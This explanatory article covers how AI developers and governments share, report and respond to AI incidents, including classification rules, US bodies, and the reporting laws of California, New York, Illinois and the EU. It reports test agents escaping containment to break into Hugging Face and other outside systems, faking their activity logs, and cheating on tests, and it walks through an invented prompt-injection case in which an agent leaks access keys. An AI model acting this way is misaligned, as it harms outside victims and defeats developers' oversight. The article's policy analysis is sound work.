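# How AI developers and governments coordinate on AI incidents: reporting channels, committees and security clearances

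## What developers and governments need to tell each other

AI incident coordination is how companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable models at the time) exchange information, and sometimes work, with the public authorities that must act when one of these models causes harm or nearly does. They coordinate through reporting laws, industry bodies, government committees and, for the most sensitive material, access to classified information. Many of the American arrangements date from 2026.

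Governments need developers to tell them about incidents because only a developer holds the records of its own training and test runs. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public site in May and August. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy would not open, so it found and submitted the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. A visa office would presumably struggle to tell such applications from incomplete ones sent by people.

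Governments know things about developers' adversaries that the developers do not. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that the United States had evidence of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held more than 16 million exchanges with it, The Next Web reported. Anthropic can close such accounts but cannot intercept foreign communications or impose sanctions, and the government cannot routinely read Anthropic's traffic. Kratsios promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies and to help them coordinate their defenses, according to Security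 Management, a trade magazine.

Investigations of espionage inside a company are divided in the same way. A company's security staff can find a recording device, but working out whether anyone abroad wanted the recordings takes subpoenas and intelligence work. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had found such a device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with planting it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

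Federal policy now acknowledges both halves of the problem. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI. He also ordered the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to build partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", which "may" include sharing threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. The agencies must therefore offer something, but they choose what, and a company can decline.

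### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to distinguish them. The comparison below follows its paper, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

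| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several directions at once | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
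| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, as recipients | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

Information sharing covers threat intelligence, test findings and lessons learned, and most of it happens before anything has gone wrong. It depends on trust, because participants stop contributing if they expect sharing to lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share this kind of information.

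An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. A law, regulation or order usually creates the duty to report, although a company can also report without being required to, as Anthropic did. A reporting regime depends on well-chosen criteria. If they are too broad, the authority receives more trivial notices than it can handle, and if they are vague, companies interpret them differently and their reports can't be compared. The Forum wants companies to share near-misses voluntarily instead of through incident reports. Near-misses are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

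Incident response means containing the damage, repairing it and recovering. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, with help from outside lawyers and forensic specialists if they need it, and from government agencies in serious cases. Security engineers define incident response more broadly than the Forum does. In an abstract that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published for a workshop in May, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services listed the four traditional phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The official definition in the White House memorandum also covers preparation and detection, but it ties "AI incident response" to degraded performance and to lost or spilled data. The visa applications fit that wording awkwardly, because the model did fill in and send the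 form, and the problem was where it sent it.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, a model that can browse the web and run code by itself, on routine software tasks. The agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions to AI systems and follows them. It sends a set of access keys to an outside server, then uses another key to log in to the network of a firm that supplies control software to water utilities. An alarm on outgoing traffic wakes an engineer at two in the morning.

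The response begins when the engineer cuts the agent's connection. The security team cancels the keys and preserves the logs. By morning, someone has called the software firm, which now has to check its own machines.

Meanwhile, the developer's lawyers conclude that the event meets the criteria of a reporting law, which in this example gives them 72 hours to report it. They send the designated authority a notice that lists the model, the time, the systems involved and the steps taken so far. They do not know who wrote the page, so the notice leaves that out.

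The developer also passes the hidden text and the page's address to other developers through an industry body. Two of them search their logs and find that their own agents had opened the same page and ignored the hidden text. Neither company is required to report its near-miss, but both may be able to explain why their agents ignored the text, which is probably the most useful information to come out of the incident.

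This case shows the reasons for the Forum's warnings about mixing the three channels. If taking part in the industry exchange could trigger a reporting duty, lawyers at the two luckier companies would advise silence. If a 72-hour notice had to state the root cause, the developer would have to guess. A reporting duty also does not ensure that anyone can respond, and a notice that reaches an unstaffed office on a Saturday would not help the water utilities.

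The Forum's points about deadlines and staffing are sound regardless of who makes them. Its point about thresholds needs more scrutiny, because the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and narrow criteria suit them. If an authority is told only about harm that has already happened, it learns of problems late. The Forum does ask for clear routes for reporting both harm and near-misses, but the exchange for near-misses is voluntary, so the authority would not learn of those at developers that don't take part.

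The invented event would also fall into two categories that federal officials have proposed. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation at the May workshop, separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause. The first category includes hidden instructions, stolen models and poisoned training data. Its test, borrowed from cybersecurity, is whether an event "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second includes criminal misuse and malfunctions, and its working definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm". The water-software case starts as an attack on the agent and ends with the agent causing harm, so two sets of guidance would apply. Anthropic's visa applications fit neither category clearly, because nobody is known to have attacked the model and the harm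 is hard to identify. They come closer to what federal guidance of October 2026 calls a control incident, a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls.

### What a government may pass on

The example might also involve an intelligence agency that has been watching the outside server for months and believes a foreign service runs it. The agency knows other addresses the service uses and what sort of keys it collects. The developer could use this information tonight, but how the agency got it is secret, and nobody on the developer's night shift is allowed to see it.

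Presidents, more than Congress, have written the American rules on such secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) established three levels, which depend on the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

- **Confidential**: damage.
- **Secret**: serious damage.
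- **Top Secret**: exceptionally grave damage.

Compartmented information, in full "sensitive compartmented information", is classified intelligence, typically about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate compartments. It is not a fourth classification level, but a reader needs approval for the compartment as well as a clearance. Special access programs apply the same idea more broadly. Under the order, senior officials may create one when particular information faces an exceptional threat and the normal rules for its level would not protect it.

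The order covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it, so a developer's own logs are normally exempt. Classification therefore limits what the government can tell developers far more than what developers can tell the government. The obstacles to developers sharing information are liability, trade secrets and embarrassment. Government contractors are a partial exception. If a contractor's employee produces information that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

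A security clearance is the government's decision that a named person may receive classified information up to a stated level. A facility clearance is its decision that a company may hold or work with classified information. A personal clearance does not by itself make it legal to keep classified documents in the holder's office.

A clearance also does not give its holder access to all information classified at that level. Under the order, a reader needs a favorable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. To establish a need to know, officials must determine that the person requires the specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". Before a cleared engineer at a developer can see what agencies know about threats to her employer, someone in the executive branch must decide that she needs the information to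 help the government do its own work.

People without a clearance can be given the tear line, the part of an intelligence report written so that it can be shared at a lower classification, often as unclassified text. The order directs officials to prepare versions at the lowest possible classification whenever practicable. In the example, the agency would send the developer a list of addresses to block without saying how it got them. The developer could act on the list but couldn't judge how good the evidence was.

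The order also lets an agency head authorize emergency disclosure to people who are not otherwise eligible for classified information, either to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible, and the information stays classified afterwards. Stolen keys alone would probably not justify such a disclosure, but an intruder at the controls of a water plant might.

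### Four kinds of body

A **task force** is a group of officials and has only the powers its members already hold. On October 13, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche created one at the Justice Department to coordinate cases about AI misuse. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, Blanche or two deputies chair it, and the other members are the FBI and representatives of the department's divisions for national security, criminal law, antitrust and other fields. The task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they bring AI-related charges, but the prosecutors still bring the charges.

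The White House has its own group, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. After Anthropic's disclosure, the force told developers that they must report incidents and remedy the harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes it as saying that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. However, its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which cites an Axios story. Developers would still face real pressure to comply, because ignoring the force would risk displeasing a government that is also a customer.

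An **advisory committee** brings in outsiders such as executives, academics and former officials. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 normally requires a balanced membership and open meetings, with exceptions for secret matters. The committee can only advise, but its members can still be influential. In June 2026, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology included the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Horizon's guide for people considering government work, the council's co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly intervened to delay an early version of that month's executive order on AI security. Some companies have councils with similar names. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, but it advises Anthropic and has no public authority.

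A **sector coordinating council** represents one critical-infrastructure sector, such as electricity or finance, in its dealings with government. Its members are companies and their trade associations, which run the council themselves, and it usually has a counterpart council of government officials. The council can agree on plans and priorities but cannot order companies to do anything, whether or not they are members.

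An **ISAC**, or information sharing and analysis center, is a membership body through which organizations in a sector share threat information day to day. Members report what they have seen, analysts sort the reports, and the center sends out warnings along with material from government. On September 3, 2026, the NSA (2026) published unclassified advice on defending networks against attackers who use AI. A week later, WaterISAC, the water sector's center, summarized it for utilities in *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026). An ISAC can set conditions for membership, but it cannot make a utility install a patch or admit to a breach.

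### Public bodies

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies new work on frontier models, and how they divide that work has kept changing since. The American federal entries below draw mainly on Horizon's June 2026 account.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department; tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
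| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Part of the Department of Homeland Security; defends civilian federal networks and advises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency in the Department of War; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June order |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | White House office of a few dozen staff; coordinates cyber policy and reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order |
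| Director of National Intelligence | Heads the US intelligence community and leads its collection on foreign AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks; not a regulator |
| California Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State emergency agency; receives frontier developers' reports of critical safety incidents under state law |

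## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the laws on reporting

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the break-in but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI had seen several warnings about its agents but did not know that they had attacked another company. The two companies matched their evidence on July 20, a week after the attack ended. American law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to any government.

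### Who knew what, and who told whom

The dates in this timeline come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
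| July 5–6 | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server; OpenAI takes it offline and tells JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice about the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attacker reached OpenAI's data |
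| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert, which nobody yet connects with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and calls Hugging Face; the companies conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish a separate review |

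OpenAI told JFrog about part of the problem on July 6, before the attack, because security engineers have long reported software flaws to whoever can fix them. There is no equally obvious contact when an agent breaks its rules. OpenAI concedes in its report that this kind of behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see at the time why the agents' messages mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

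Hugging Face had already publicly described a break-in when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials, so they could call the company. Hugging Face told them that it had replaced two of the same credentials during its response and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders or had not disclosed the break-in, OpenAI would have had much less evidence for making the match.

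OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to learn what its agents had done, and told the public a day later. The company took 23 days from the June 27 alert, and about 55 from the first observations in May, to understand that its agents were attacking outsiders. The full technical report came 36 days after the public statement.

Most of what outsiders know about what OpenAI knew at each point comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, published a 91-page review, but OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the reviewers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)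 gives a shorter window, from July 7 to July 13. Both windows leave out the first signs in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack.

It is harder to establish when the government heard about the incident, and from whom. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking spree only after someone had notified the FBI.

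After OpenAI's public statement, the White House said it was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the Office of the National Cyber Director and OpenAI whether OpenAI had notified federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not answered by July 23. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

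That leaves open which authorities OpenAI spoke to, and whether it did so before or after telling the public. In describing the initial response, its technical report mentions Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, but no public authority. A formal reporting duty would at least have produced a dated notice.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. The case came before a parliamentary hearing on October 6. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that its models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. This appears to refer to the same episode. IBTimes UK's *California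 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarizes the complaint.

The delays differ greatly between the two cases. The ranges for Medicare run from the first to the last day of August.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the first access to OpenAI's knowledge of it | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From OpenAI's knowledge to its notice to the victim | Same day | 10 to 40 days |
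| From the first access to OpenAI's notice to the victim | 9 days | 84 days |

The hearing took place 26 days after the notice and 110 days after the access.

Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so even a strict deadline would have shortened only the 10 to 40 days between OpenAI learning of the incident and telling the Australian government. The longer delay came before OpenAI knew. Better monitoring would have helped shorten that delay, as would a faster search of old test records once OpenAI knew from the Hugging Face case what to look for.

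In a July 28 update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on several other services, and that it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly. It set no deadline for these notifications.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, took up this question within days of OpenAI's statement. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the answer was arguably no. Three American states have reporting laws for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and, according to Arnold and Llerena, define the term identically. An event qualifies if it meets any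 one of these conditions:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

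The breach physically hurt nobody, so the conditions on stolen weights and on loss of control do not apply. The condition on catastrophic risk is harder to assess. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of the developer or user.

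OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct qualifies, but the damage was far below the required scale. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Only the condition on deception remains, and Arnold and Llerena tested each part of it. In July they could not say whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had merely used every means available to solve the task, because nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is stronger now. Mission Local reports that METR's review found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a plain way to subvert a developer's monitoring, although people can still argue about whether an agent can intend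 to deceive.

The California law's exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack targets in a closed environment, not to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena read the exception the same way. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but that is broader than the law's text.

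They thought the hardest part to meet was the last, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little. But this part of the statute requires evidence of risk rather than harm, and the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the dangers. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and took it as a sign that abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. Still, a prosecutor would have to connect the theft of test answers to a future event with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a court might well find that connection too speculative.

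The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow of that office told a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

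Arnold and Llerena's "arguably" therefore still seems right, though the evidence from August weakens one of their reasons for it. Their more important criticism is that a developer must work out whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it can tell whether it has to report an incident. A government would want the report to help answer those questions.

A clear duty to report would have changed little in this breach. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery, so a report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. The report would also have been short, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

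A duty to report the earlier warnings might have mattered more, depending on the deadline. A 15-day deadline counted from the June 27 alert would have expired on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Under the 48-hour deadline that California's advisers proposed in November, OpenAI would have had to report the compromised server by July 7, the day it restarted its evaluations. It is unclear whether an official who read a few lines about a server would have asked OpenAI to wait.

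### The reporting laws compared

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, sets out the details. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has summarized the code's reporting rules. The description of the California penalty comes from the law firm O'Melveny.

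| | California, SB 53 | European Union, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the four conditions for a critical safety incident | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
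| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, reasons for reporting, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
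| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies | Authorities must protect trade secrets; they may share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
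| In force | January 1, 2026 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

California's law applies to models that a company uses only internally, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, more than 10^26 operations, and not by whether outsiders can use it. An incident in internal testing that harms another company is therefore reportable if it meets one of the four conditions, which in practice means deaths, injuries, enormous damage or dangerous deception. A theft of data or source code alone would not be enough.

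New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer there is the same. New York has a stricter deadline, requiring notice to an office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, New York's law, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena also criticize some of the state laws, particularly Illinois's, for restricting what the state may do with companies' assessments of their internal models. A finding that matters for national security could therefore stay in a state agency that can do little about it.

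Whether European law required OpenAI to report the breach depends on the model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the hacking, so the exemption probably covers it. The case for reporting is stronger for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was a version of a commercial product. Under the code, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even so, the European Commission could not yet have fined anyone, because its power to do so began 20 days after the attack ended.

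The European reports would be far more useful than California's to someone trying to understand an incident. A company rarely knows the cause in the first week, but it can add what it learns in the updates and final report that follow. California's report takes a company perhaps an afternoon and gives the state about as much information as a press release would.

SB 53 partly makes up for this in two ways. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own notice. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could alert the state to a worrying internal model before anything goes wrong. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has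 a reason to assess less, or less carefully, if reporting depends on an assessment and no law sets a minimum standard for one.

The statute also lets the office accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's if they are at least substantially equivalent. The federal rules could take the form of a guidance document. A developer could then comply with the California law by reporting to the federal government.

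None of this would have helped the Australian government much. SB 53 does not authorize California officials to pass a report to foreign governments, and its reporting section does not require a developer to tell the victim. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to exchange selected information about such incidents. They note that the European Act already permits such exchanges under confidentiality agreements.

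### What developers had promised

Developers' voluntary commitments did not fill the gap either. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of the five had promised to notify a government when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

Anthropic promised to tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, a level on the company's own scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to its page on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),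 so the Anthropic wording quoted here comes from the earlier version.

These promises concern what a model can do. A company informs the government if it assesses a model and concludes that it is dangerous. An accident with a model that the company considers manageable would not trigger them, so even if OpenAI had adopted either promise, the breach would not clearly have obliged it to notify anyone.

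Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed to have gone further, telling the institute that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with relevant government agencies. Chinese regulations also require AI services to report unlawful content and its misuse to the authorities, but these rules mainly cover what a model produces for users rather than an agent's attack on a server during a test.

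OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, on-call staff and close coordination between its research, safety, legal and policy teams. Those plans fell short in June, when the on-call staff saw the problem and let the evaluation continue. In its August report OpenAI promised to settle in advance who can pause an experiment and who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate". These notices are for victims, and OpenAI decides when they are appropriate. Any reporting to government remained voluntary until the White House demanded incident reports in October 2026.

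### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to get the information by other means. He announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

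The state also says that OpenAI would not give it the details. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The count of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control, and IBTimes UK cautions against reading it as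 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on a failure to report under SB 53. This is consistent with the view of the state's emergency officials that OpenAI had no duty to report. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. A lawsuit is a slow way to find out what happened in a test. Four months after the breach, the state and OpenAI were still arguing over what the company had to hand over.

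### Proposals for a wider duty

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, an earlier, stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

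OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, and so would access to non-public Medicare data if the agents got around security controls to reach it. The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted to the State Department probably would not, since the model used a public form. The compromised server of July 5 is a borderline case. It belonged to OpenAI, but the definition covers conduct that "could" bypass a third party's controls, and agents capable of taking over this server could plainly do the same elsewhere. A legislature that wanted such cases reported as early warnings would have to say so explicitly.

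Newsom moved in the same direction in September, when he asked state agencies to propose ways of extending the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom has since said that his administration has drafted legislation, which he wants lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to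 Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

The main practical objection, raised by the Frontier Model Forum, is that broad criteria produce too many unimportant reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services likewise told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The worry is reasonable, because Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt counted as deception, a large developer might have something to report every day.

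Arnold and Llerena propose varying what companies must report with the seriousness of the event. A wide range of events would require a brief notice, and only the worst would require a detailed report. Companies could report many events periodically, in aggregated and anonymous form. If an incident is still under way, a company could send a simple notice first and explain later. A regulator with the power to write rules could also drop types of event from the list of reportable events once people understand them well. The list would cover events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected behavior or a failure of a safeguard.

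Judging by the figures from the lawsuit, this could work. A small specialist office could handle eighty or so reports from one of the largest developers, provided that developers had to report only actual losses of control, not every attempt to cheat.

The events of June 27 are better evidence for the objection. OpenAI's on-call staff had the logs, knew the systems and could question colleagues, and they still decided that the evaluation could go on. A state official with a short notice would have had less to work with. But an outside office might have a view of several companies at once, which OpenAI lacked. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents within days of OpenAI's statement. An official who had received notices from all three might have seen that they shared a problem each company thought was isolated.

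Aggregated and delayed reports would suit that purpose but are of little use to a victim. Arnold and Llerena suggest that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage first. That may be fine for a regulator studying trends, but Hugging Face needed to know at once which of its credentials the agents held, and the Australian government had a similar need to know about its portal. A law could set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for explaining the incident to the state.

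## Anthropic's test models and the federal guidance on control incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. It published the first results on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's statement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. One unreleased model stopped its attack after identifying the target as a real organization, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

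That first search missed a fourth breach. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did in a test, and Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant ones. The agents overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across these tests in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a breach from January. Anthropic therefore took at least six months to learn of the breach, and might have taken longer if it had not been preparing records for an outside reviewer.

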